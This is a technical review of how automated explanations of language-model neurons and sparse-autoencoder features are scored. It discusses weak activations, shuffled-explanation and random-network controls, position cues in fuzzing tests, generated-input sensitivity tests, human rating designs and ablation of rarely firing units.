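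A feature from layer 32 gave the opposite result. Given its top passages, the explainer wrote that the feature fires on descriptions of food, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. Given passages from the whole range, it wrote a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words that signal possession, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, close to guessing. The weak firings may have been noise that confused the explainer.

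The scores suggest instead that most of the weak firings fitted the explanation, and that the explainer had failed to find the pattern in them. If the test had the usual 200 passages, an accuracy of 0.89 means 22 errors. Even if all 22 were missed firings from the weaker half of the range, the scorer still recognised 28 of the 50 passages from that half as being about food. This also helps explain why OpenAI got better results from top passages, since strong examples can be the best material for writing an explanation that has to hold for weak ones too.

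### The top examples change with the dataset

Which activations count as strong depends on the text. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) recorded activations on 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with the dates of historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern looks convincing to someone who hasn't seen the others. Across 25 neurons, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

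They also compared the activations behind these patterns. In 38% of the comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped, so quite different sentences activated the neuron to a similar degree. In the other 62%, all of the top ten activations in one dataset were weaker than all of those in the other. Someone who had only the dataset with the weaker activations would have unknowingly explained the neuron from activations well below its real peak.

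Finding a pattern among a neuron's top examples may not mean much. Two annotators both found one in 80% of the lists of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions, and 14% of the lists of sentences drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns in random directions partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of related sentences.

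A better test is whether a pattern grows steadily with activation. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words within a single dataset, but only 7.4% in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia sets. If the trends in the two datasets had nothing to do with each other, about 6% of pairs would still pass both. (These "neurons" are entries in BERT's final summary of a whole sentence, so the exact figures may not hold for neurons that respond token by token.)

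### What newer methods add

Methods from 2026 separate a neuron's meanings more finely, but they don't necessarily cover the weak part of its range. With NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. An older method described one Llama neuron as firing on certain US cities, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three explanations: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions or events, and populated places anywhere in the world.

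These explanations all start from the passages that activate the neuron most, so a response like neuron 136's to dogs would probably be missed. Liu and colleagues chose the 200 neurons in each layer that fire most often, so they did not test neurons that fire rarely. Rewriting the explanations raised their correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 over the same method without rewriting. But each explanation could go through five rounds of eight candidates, and the method kept the best scorer, so part of the gain may be due to selection.

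*Beyond Top Activations* evaluates explanations of image neurons across their whole activation range, but only as descriptions of what activates a neuron. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether the weak activations matter.

### Whether to treat weak activations as noise

There are good reasons to leave weak activations out of an explanation. Under superposition, features share the same neurons, so an input about one thing can slightly activate neurons that mainly respond to something else. Later layers may have learned to filter out these side effects, and listing them all would make an explanation longer without making it more useful. Weak activations are also hard to describe. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* cites 2023 work by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that people can often understand a neuron's highest activations but soon struggle as more of the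 range is included. A 2023 method by Rosa and colleagues explains five bands of activation separately and produces 15 concepts per neuron.

Resolving the disagreement requires knowing how later layers respond to small activations. If they respond in proportion, 1,000 activations of 0.3 have about the same total effect as 38 activations of 8. If they ignore activations below some threshold above 0.3, the 1,000 weak activations have no effect. The answer may differ between neurons.

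To check whether a particular neuron's weak activations are just noise, an explainer can describe passages from the weak band alone, and a scorer can test the description on other weak passages mixed with silent ones. The same procedure should also be run on random groups of silent passages, because an explainer will find apparent patterns there too. If the description of the weak band does clearly better than those of the silent groups, the weak activations are not just noise. If it does no better, the result is less informative, since the explainer may have missed a pattern, as it did with the food feature. The check should also include setting only the weak activations to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions change.

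If the weak activations have a recognisable pattern and affect the output, they belong in the explanation. If they have a pattern but no effect, it is reasonable to leave them out and label the explanation "strong firings only". If they affect the output but nobody can describe what they have in common, the explanation is incomplete, and it would be wrong to call the weak activations noise.

### Reporting strength next to the score

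Each score should come with the neuron's peak activation and the median peak in its layer, measured on the same text. If the peak is 0.05 and the layer median is 2.5, for example, a score of 0.8 may describe very little activity. A single odd token can set the maximum, so the average of the ten highest activations from different documents is a safer measure of the peak. For ordinary neurons, it is best to multiply each neuron's peak by the length of its output weight vector before comparing peaks. In models whose activations can be strongly negative, the report should also include the neuron's lowest activation.

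Reports should also give the score separately for each activation band. For the example neuron with activations of 0.3 and 8, bands of equal width between 0 and the peak, like the eight that *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* uses in its charts, separate the weak firings from the strong ones. Tenths with equal numbers of firings work badly for this neuron, because nine of them would contain only weak firings and strong ones would make up just a tenth of the top one. Equal-width bands may contain few firings at the high end, so reports should include the number of firings in each band.

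Recall is useful for each band when reported with the false-positive rate on silent passages. If recall is 0.3 in the weakest band and the explanation also fits 30% of silent passages, it does not distinguish weak activation from silence. Ten passages per band are enough to compare methods over 500 features, but too few to judge one band of one feature, because the confidence interval for recall is too wide.

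Reports should give the threshold for "active" both in the neuron's own units and as a share of its overall peak. EleutherAI describes an option that marks tokens for the explainer if they exceed a chosen share of the highest activation in that passage. With a share of one half, a token at 0.3 is marked in a passage that peaks at 0.4 but not in one that peaks at 8. A fixed threshold for the whole neuron would treat the token the same way in both passages. With a threshold of 0.8, the entry for the example neuron could read: "peak 8; active above 0.8 (10% of peak); recall 1.0 above the threshold and 0 below it; 99% of non-zero activations fall below it".

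## Testing whether a score depends on the explanation at all

A scorer may get most answers right for reasons unrelated to the explanation. For example, the activating passages may share a layout, or the marks may fall in positions that give away the answer. The simplest check is to swap in another neuron's explanation and score again. It also helps to measure how well a rule can do without any explanation, and how well the whole pipeline does on a network with random weights.

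### Swapping the explanations

In a shuffled control, the scorer judges a neuron's passages using an explanation written for a different neuron. Everything else stays the same. If the score hardly changes, the scorer was not using the explanation.

In an October 2026 preprint, Chen ran this control on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It scored 0.197 with GPT-4's explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so its score depended almost entirely on having the right explanation. Two small open models of the same type scored 0.012 and 0.000, no better than with shuffled explanations. Without the control, a reader could have attributed those low scores to bad explanations.

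One shuffled explanation per neuron is enough to test a scorer over hundreds of neurons, but not to test the explanation of a single neuron. To test a single explanation, one can compare its score on the neuron's passages with the scores of 19 explanations borrowed from other neurons. If all 20 were equally irrelevant, the real one would come first only one time in 20. The borrowed explanations should come from neurons in the same layer with similar firing rates, because broad explanations fit many more passages than narrow ones. If only two test passages activate the neuron, several explanations may tie for first place, which gives little evidence about whether the real one is relevant.

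A large drop in the score when explanations are shuffled can also exaggerate how much the right explanations contribute, because wrong ones can mislead the scorer. Chen trained a small scorer on passages for 360 SAE features and tested it on 100 others. It reached a correlation of 0.526 with the right explanations and kept only 31% of that with shuffled ones. But the same model trained with no explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of the full score.

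### Rules that ignore the explanation

An explanation-free rule predicts the answers from how the test items were built, such as the position or number of marks, without using the explanation or the words in the passage. Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the best such rule on the same items and does no better than that rule when the explanations are shuffled.

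Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs do not meet this standard. Chen examined 1,001 runs covering 500 randomly chosen SAE features from GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 activating passages and five silent ones, far fewer than the 200 in the site's description of its fuzzing test. The activating passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the centre token. That token is therefore marked in nearly all activating passages and almost no silent ones. A rule that checks only whether the centre token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations averaged 0.838.

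Counting the marks works almost as well, partly because of weak activations. In an activating passage, Neuronpedia's code marks only tokens that reach 30% of the passage's maximum. In a silent passage, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating passage, including weakly active ones. Silent passages therefore average 3.6 marks and activating passages 1.9. The gap should be widest for features with many weak activations, though Chen does not test this.

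| Source of the passages | Rule based on one position | Rule based on the number of marks | Language model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (1,001 runs) | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B (27 runs) | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current code | 0.978 | 0.944 | No stored scores |

The Gemma passages are longer and not centred, so the position rule fails there, but the number of marks still reveals the answer. EleutherAI's current code no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks the same position in silent passages. It also reuses a random seed, so the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 test passages for every feature. SAEBench's detection test avoids the problem with marks by showing passages without them.

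For any cue of this kind, there is a limit on what a rule can achieve:

$$\text{best balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the cue's distribution differs between activating and silent passages. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose all of the silent passages and 10% of the activating passages have exactly four marks. Then TV is 0.9, and the best rule scores 0.95 by accepting passages with any other number of marks.

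The figure of 0.979 is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the site's code and had to infer which version of the code the site had used. If the marks in silent passages fell at random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880 and would no longer clearly beat the language models, but the counting rule would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on those positions.

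Even if a rule beats the scorers, they may not be using the same cue. Chen looked at three scorers on another 50 features from the same SAE and found, for each scorer, 16 passages where following the centre mark would give the wrong answer. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages that had no centre mark, and rejected all five silent passages that had one. This suggests that the scorers were not following the centre mark, though 16 passages is a very small sample. They tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was also more accurate. They may have used the number of marks, or some features may just be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

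### Telling passages apart and telling tokens apart

The simulation score has a similar weakness because it pools the tokens from all passages. OpenAI's released files list each neuron's five most activating passages first, followed by the random ones. Chen predicted activity on every token of the first five passages and none on the rest. Over 400 neurons, this rule scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations of the same passages, and it scored higher on 287 of the neurons.

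Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages, so it could not have used the rule. But the comparison shows that it is possible to score 0.2 without knowing which token makes the neuron fire.

One can find out how much of a score comes from telling passages apart by splitting the correlation into two parts:

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w$$

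The first term is the between-passage part and the second is the within-passage part. Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The between-passage correlation $r_b$ is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length. The within-passage correlation $r_w$ is the correlation between the real and predicted activations after each has had its passage average subtracted.

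Suppose the test has one active passage with activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and one silent passage with 0, 0, 0, 0. The passage averages are 2 and 0, and the overall average is 1. The squared differences from the overall average sum to 56. Replacing every activation with its passage average reduces this sum to 8, so $\eta^2 = 8/56$ and $\eta \approx 0.38$. A predictor that outputs the passage average at every position therefore scores 0.38.

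| Predictions for the active and silent passages | Within-passage part | Between-passage part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 (perfect) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 0, 0 (averages only) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 (right passage, wrong token) | −0.29 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, 0, 8, 0 (right token, but in both passages) | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |

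A simulator that can identify the right passage, but can't reliably identify the token, scores better if it spreads its prediction over the whole passage than if it predicts a single wrong token.

A predictor that gives every token in a passage the same value can score at most $\eta$. In OpenAI's data, $\eta$ averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. Jev scores 0.037 higher than GPT-4 on these neurons, but 0.027 of that lead comes from telling passages apart and only 0.010 from telling tokens apart within them.

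The rest of this paragraph is an inference about rare neurons, not one of Chen's results. If a neuron fires often, some of the random passages also contain activity, so knowing which passages came from the top only partly reveals which ones are active. If it fires rarely, nearly all the random passages contain no activity, and knowing which passages came from the top is almost enough to tell which are active. A vague explanation that names the topic of the top passages can then earn the whole between-passage part of the score.

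The score a predictor can get from knowing only which passages are active depends on how the neuron fires. In a test with five active and five silent passages of 64 tokens each, and $k$ equally strong firings in every active passage, such a predictor scores $\sqrt{k/(128-k)}$, which is 0.09 for one firing per passage, 0.26 for eight and 0.58 for 32. The risk of a high score from this knowledge alone is therefore greatest for a neuron that is silent on most texts but fires throughout those on one topic. For a neuron that fires on a single word, the score depends mainly on how well the predictor locates firings within passages, which this test would measure from only five firings.

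### Test passages without the position cue

Chen also built a test set without the position cue, using ordinary web text. For each of 49 SAE features from GPT-2 small, it has 64-token passages, typically five that contain a firing and five random ones. The firing can be anywhere in the passage. Predicting the same position for every feature scores only 0.015, even when the best position is chosen with the answers known.

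| Simulator | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 comes from within passages, so Jev does use the explanations to find the active tokens. The evidence for Llama, an open model from Meta, is more mixed. Llama's scores clearly depend on having the right explanation, but they are about the same as those of a rule that uses each feature's own best position. That rule is a hard standard because finding those positions requires the real activations.

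All the features come from a single autoencoder. Jev is a closed commercial model, and its makers have not disclosed its training data. That data could include OpenAI's public release, but Chen computed the activations for the new passages for this study.

Some attempts to remove the position cue don't work. Chen joined four of the stored passages into a longer one, but the peaks were then at the centres of the four pieces. A rule based on those centres scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

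Recomputing activations on new text can also introduce an error. GPT-2's first position has an unusually large internal value, so the SAE needs a start-of-text marker before each passage. Adding the marker raised the median correlation between Chen's activations and Neuronpedia's from 0.08 to 0.98. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that such outliers also inflate the usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs a layer.

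To fix this in fuzzing, one would give each silent passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length. A rule that uses only the marks would then have an expected score of at most 0.5. Chen derived this result but did not build such a test.

It remains unclear whether the cues change which features look well explained. Jev's scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new passages, and 0.51 with the scores of the rule that predicts activity only on the centre token. The results did not meet the criterion for harmful reordering that Chen had set in advance, but with 49 features, the test could miss a moderate effect. In simulated rankings, it began to detect harm only when the position cue had a weight of 0.6 in the stored scores. A ranking based on the stored passages may therefore be roughly right, but the scores themselves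 are a poor measure of how good the explanations are.

### Networks with random weights

The controls so far test whether the scorer uses the explanation, while a random network tests whether a high score means the neuron or feature represents something learned in training.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and others had random embeddings too. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing.

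For the largest model, the scores from trained and random networks largely overlapped. When a further control gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell close to chance. An ordinary random network scores higher than this control because it still gives each word a consistent vector, which an SAE can pick up. For instance, one feature from an untrained network fired on the word "papers", and the explainer correctly named the word.

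That explanation deserves a good score as a description of what activates the feature, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that training had produced a concept of papers. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that an SAE may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs.

They looked for the missing difference by measuring how widely each feature's activation is spread across tokens:

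$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of the feature's total activation in its most activating passages. A feature that fires on one word has an entropy $H$ of 0, while one that fires equally on four words has an entropy of about 1.39. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks, but in random networks it stayed lower and did not rise in the same way. Some features in the trained networks also fired on many different words and still had accurate explanations.

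Other results show a clearer difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in the smallest Pythia models, and they cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because individual words already match concepts and occur rarely.

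This matters especially for rare features, which may fire rarely just because they respond to a single rare word. Such a feature is easy to explain whether the network is trained or random, so a high score for a rare feature is weak evidence that the network learned anything beyond the word itself. Reporting the entropy beside the score would show which features depend on a single word.

### Autoencoders with random parts

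Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the layer's activity. They fixed one or the other at random values during training. In a looser version, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

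For each SAE from Gemma-2-2B, 200 features were explained, and each explanation was scored on 50 activating and 50 silent passages. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the looser version. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5).

The closeness of 0.88 and 0.90 is less surprising than it seems, because an explanation describes when a feature fires, and the looser version freely trains the encoder, which determines when that happens. Its decoder can also move far from its random start. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any other direction, while two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The version with a fixed encoder is the better control for explanation scores, and it scored much lower.

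Across 30 comparisons, each with three training runs, the ordinary SAE was also significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at detecting concepts from a single feature in 21, and at editing facts in 20. The explanation scores came from a single run, so it is unclear whether 0.88 and 0.90 really differ. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs as such.

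One objection is that SAE features may be meaningful only in groups. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers usually label and manipulate features one at a time. They also tested how well groups of five features detect concepts, and the ordinary SAE beat the best random baseline by only 3% to 8%.

Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying for rare features. They created 3,200 known features with firing rates from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, and trained four kinds of SAE to find them. Three kinds found only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth found 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Yet the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. If real SAEs have the same bias, an accurate explanation of a rarely firing SAE feature may describe a unit that matches nothing the language model represents. However, the artificial features fired independently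 of one another, unlike real ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also looked at rarely firing features in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. These features fired on fewer than 0.1% of images. They judged by eye that some features from trained SAEs showed a clearer concept than features from random SAEs, but that many were ambiguous. They did not score any explanations.

### Functions with known descriptions

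An older approach gets around the lack of ground truth by using functions whose correct descriptions are known. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions that take numbers, strings or words. Some imitate neurons, such as one that returns a value near 1 for words about road transport. GPT-4 could choose inputs to try on a function before describing it.

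Another language model scored each description of a neuron-like function by choosing which of three words fitted the description. GPT-4's descriptions led to the right choice 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This rose to 89% when GPT-4 started with ten example words, two of them related to the concept the function responded to. Without examples, GPT-4 tended to try common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. An explainer has the same difficulty with a neuron that rarely fires if it starts with no recorded examples of the neuron firing.

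Scores also depended heavily on the test. For functions on strings, GPT-4's descriptions were enough to pick the right example out of three 82% of the time. When GPT-4 wrote code for the same functions, only 23% of the programs gave the right output on every test input. Choosing from three examples is easier because the wrong ones come from other functions, so even a vague description can rule them out. Detection is easy for the same reason when the passages where the neuron doesn't fire are chosen at random.

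Schwettmann and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities, since it does not check whether a method produces useful insights about real models. Its success rates are out of date because they come from 2023 models. But the idea is still useful for checking a scorer. A researcher can write a function that fires on one input in 10,000, give the scorer its true description, and see how that description scores. If it scores only 0.8, the missing 0.2 comes from the scorer or the test, and a correct explanation of a similar neuron will probably lose about as much.

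## Checking a doubtful score with new inputs, human raters and interventions

Tests with swapped explanations or known functions can show whether a scorer works, but they provide no new data about a neuron that has, say, only six recorded firings. To learn more about the neuron, a researcher can write new text and see whether the neuron fires on it, ask people to judge inputs, or change the neuron's activation and observe the model's output.

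### Writing text that should make the neuron fire

In a generated-input test, a language model writes sentences that fit the explanation, the subject model is run on them, and the researcher measures the share that make the neuron fire. This share is the explanation's precision on sentences of this kind. Generating 20 sentences takes no more work for a neuron that fires once in a million tokens than for one that fires once in 100. If all 20 make the neuron fire, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 0.83 to 1.

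Huang and colleagues carried out the first large audit of this kind. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%). For each neuron, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and used GPT-3.5 to classify each one as fitting the explanation or not. They then checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

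The precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 give an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real explanations do contain information. But among these 300 neurons, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation. The result therefore shows only that the score gives little help in choosing among the top-scoring explanations; it may still help distinguish an explanation that scores 0.2 from one that scores 0.8.

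Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between high simulation scores and low precision to the original test's five random passages, which seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad. Testing the neuron on sentences written to fit the explanation reveals this easily.

The errors also show how to improve an explanation. The neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Google" and "Facebook" too when they came after "on", and it did not fire on days without "on" before them. Someone who saw both kinds of error could add the preposition to the explanation. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

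A weakness of the audit is that it counts any activation above zero as a firing, so 0.02 counts as much as 5. This makes high precision easier to achieve and high recall harder, because a GPT-2 neuron can activate slightly on text unrelated to its main pattern. A higher threshold might have given higher recall and lower precision for the same explanations.

### Why generated text says little about recall

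A researcher can produce text that fits an explanation on demand, but has no comparable way to produce text that makes the neuron fire *without* fitting the explanation. Twenty sentences about days of the week would never have shown that the neuron also fires on "Facebook". Measuring recall requires a sample of the neuron's firings, and that sample has to come from ordinary text, so the audit had to search existing text as well as write new sentences.

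Testing a neuron on sentences that narrowly fail to fit its explanation can reveal some of the firings the explanation misses. Huang and colleagues tested a neuron with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They took sentences that fitted it and swapped each key adjective for its opposite, so that "negligible impact" became "drastic impact". The neuron's activations on the two sets had similar distributions, so it apparently responds to the size of a change, whether small or large. Anyone can write such pairs, even for a neuron with very few firings, but they only reveal missed firings on text close to the explanation. When the researchers read through 100 explanations that had missed some firings, at least six had missed firings on opposites, and most of the others had missed firings with no visible relation to the explanation.

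Precision on generated text can also differ from precision on ordinary text. A neuron explained as "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". In a list of 20 colours, "magenta" counts as much as "red", although "red" is far more common in real text. Generated text is therefore good for finding where an explanation fails, but less so for estimating how often it fails in use.

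### Features that score well and stay silent

If a feature doesn't fire on a generated sentence, either the explanation or the feature may be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, remove one of these possibilities by leaving out the explanation. They collect 15 short passages that activate an SAE feature, ten of them from its strongest activations, and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that make it fire. (This corresponds to precision, with "resembles the examples" in place of "fits the explanation".)

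The test covered 2,061 features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. The results were compared with SAEBench's detection score, which requires an explanation. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on detection, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, meaning they fired on at most two of the ten texts written to imitate their own examples.

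Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity. Two firings out of ten are compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 0.03 to 0.56. But chance can't explain all the low scores. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.85, about 13 would score 0.5 or below, and almost certainly none would score 0.2 or below.

The detection score misses the problem because its random silent passages are unlikely to resemble the activating examples.

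Feature absorption is one known reason a feature may not fire on texts that fit its explanation. For example, a feature for mathematics may stop firing on algebra because a second, more specific feature fires there instead, and training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer features at once. To check for absorption, a researcher can look at which other features fire on the texts where the expected one does not.

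Some features had the reverse mismatch, with high sensitivity but a low detection score. On inspection, most of these seemed perfectly interpretable to Tian and colleagues, who attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated scoring. This is plausible because SAEBench usually scores a feature on only 14 sequences, so two wrong answers lower the score to 0.86. Across all the features, the correlation between sensitivity and detection score was only 0.24.

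Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline with width remained after the researchers controlled for firing rate, and it appeared in all seven types of autoencoder they tried.

These results exclude the rarest features. A feature needed at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens, or about one per 133,000 tokens, and had to keep firing when the researchers cut each example down to a few words around the point where it fired. In the widest autoencoder, 79% of features failed at least one of these conditions. The remaining features are the easiest to test, so the true share of insensitive features could be higher.

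The method could still work for a feature with six firings. All six can go to the writer, because the new texts take the place of the held-out passages. The main danger is that the writer copies the examples. Tian and colleagues found that a new text and an example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, slightly less often than two real examples did (3.7%). This check needs repeating with only six examples, because they give the writer much less to vary and may all come from one document.

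### Asking people

Generated-text tests depend on a model's judgement of what fits, which people can check. Tian and colleagues mixed 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their features with 24 real activating passages and 16 texts written for other features, without telling the raters which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real passages, and judged only one failed text unrelated. So the failures were mostly due to features not activating on text that fit, rather than to the model writing unsuitable text. However, one of the researchers helped with the rating, and the sample included only features with high detection scores, whose patterns are easiest to see.

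Human raters can also replace the scorer. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that labeling the full image dataset for one explanation costs about $600, and that evaluating a few thousand neurons would cost around $1 million.

Two techniques bring this down. The first is importance sampling, which uses the recorded activations and SigLIP's quick estimates to choose which images raters see. The published version also draws 20% of the images uniformly at random, and it needs about one-thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling alone. But the uniform draws help little when a neuron rarely fires. If an on-off neuron fires on one image in 1,000 and its explanation fits twice as many, 180 uniformly drawn images have only about a 16% chance of including one that the explanation gets wrong.

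The second technique combines the ratings. Suppose each rater is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, and the concept is present in an image with prior probability $p$. If $k$ of $m$ raters see the concept, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is really there:

$$\frac{p\,(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{m-k}}{p\,(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{m-k} + (1-p)\,\eta^{k}\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

The researchers estimated $\eta$ at about 23% for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Oikarinen and colleagues had measured 13% in the study's first version. The prior can be a fixed 5%, or it can come from SigLIP's guess for that image. With three raters and an error rate of 23%, the formula gives:

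| Raters who see the concept | Majority vote | Prior of 5% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.997 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 |

With a prior of 5%, two votes out of three are much more likely to be a mistake than correct, but a majority vote treats them as certainty. If the concept is present in only one image in 1,000, even three votes out of three on a randomly drawn image leave only a 4% chance that it is there. Combining the ratings with the prior reduces the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. The formula assumes that raters err independently, but an ambiguous image can mislead all three in the same way.

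Together the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The final study cost $2,160 and covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image. Uniform sampling with majority votes would have cost around $90,000 for the same accuracy. Methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones, apparently because they focus on the strongest activations and vary in quality from neuron to neuron.

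This design is less useful for a single doubtful neuron than its price suggests, because its expected error is 20% to 25% of the true correlation. Those errors average out when someone compares methods over 100 neurons, but not when they check just one. The paid raters also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, while three of the researchers agreed well on a set of test images. One careful person reading 100 inputs will probably learn more about one neuron than a crowd will, provided that person doesn't know which inputs made it fire. If nobody has the time, SigLIP alone can do the scoring. Its error on images was only about 15% higher than the human study's, though this may not hold for text.

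### Changing the activation

New inputs and human judgements test whether an explanation describes what activates a neuron. Testing how the neuron affects the model's output requires changing its activation.

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions. For example, they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replaced one neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. They wrote similar tasks for other concepts, such as verb tenses and capital cities, kept only inputs that the model answered correctly, and tried 256 pairs of inputs for each task. They then measured the share of pairs in which the answer changed as predicted.

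They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this effect, so they changed groups. For each concept they ranked a layer's neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations tied them to it, and replaced the top 1%, the top 6% and so on. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, replacing these neurons worked no better than replacing randomly chosen ones. Replacing neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test inputs worked far better than replacing either of those groups, and in the first layer the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The explanations were therefore poor at identifying the neurons that carried the concepts.

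The single-neuron test is so strict that a rare neuron can hardly pass it. Suppose a neuron fires on one year out of 30. If the researcher pairs the years at random, only about 7% of the pairs include that year. In the other 93%, the neuron doesn't fire in either run, so the swap changes nothing and counts as a failure. Even a neuron that fully controlled the answer for its own year would score only about 3%, because switching it on can produce that year's answer, but switching it off can't produce another year's.

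The same problem affects ablation, in which the researcher sets an activation to zero. If an SAE feature fires once in 100,000 tokens, a run over 10,000 random tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no firing at all, and the measured effect is then exactly zero. A longer run is more likely to include a firing, but it averages the effect over many tokens where the feature doesn't fire. If removing the feature raises the model's loss by 0.5 wherever it fires, the average rise over all tokens is 0.000005, which looks negligible. Researchers therefore need to test a rare neuron on passages where it fires, measuring the effect at the firing token and the tokens after it. For comparison, they can remove another unit of similar strength from the same passages.

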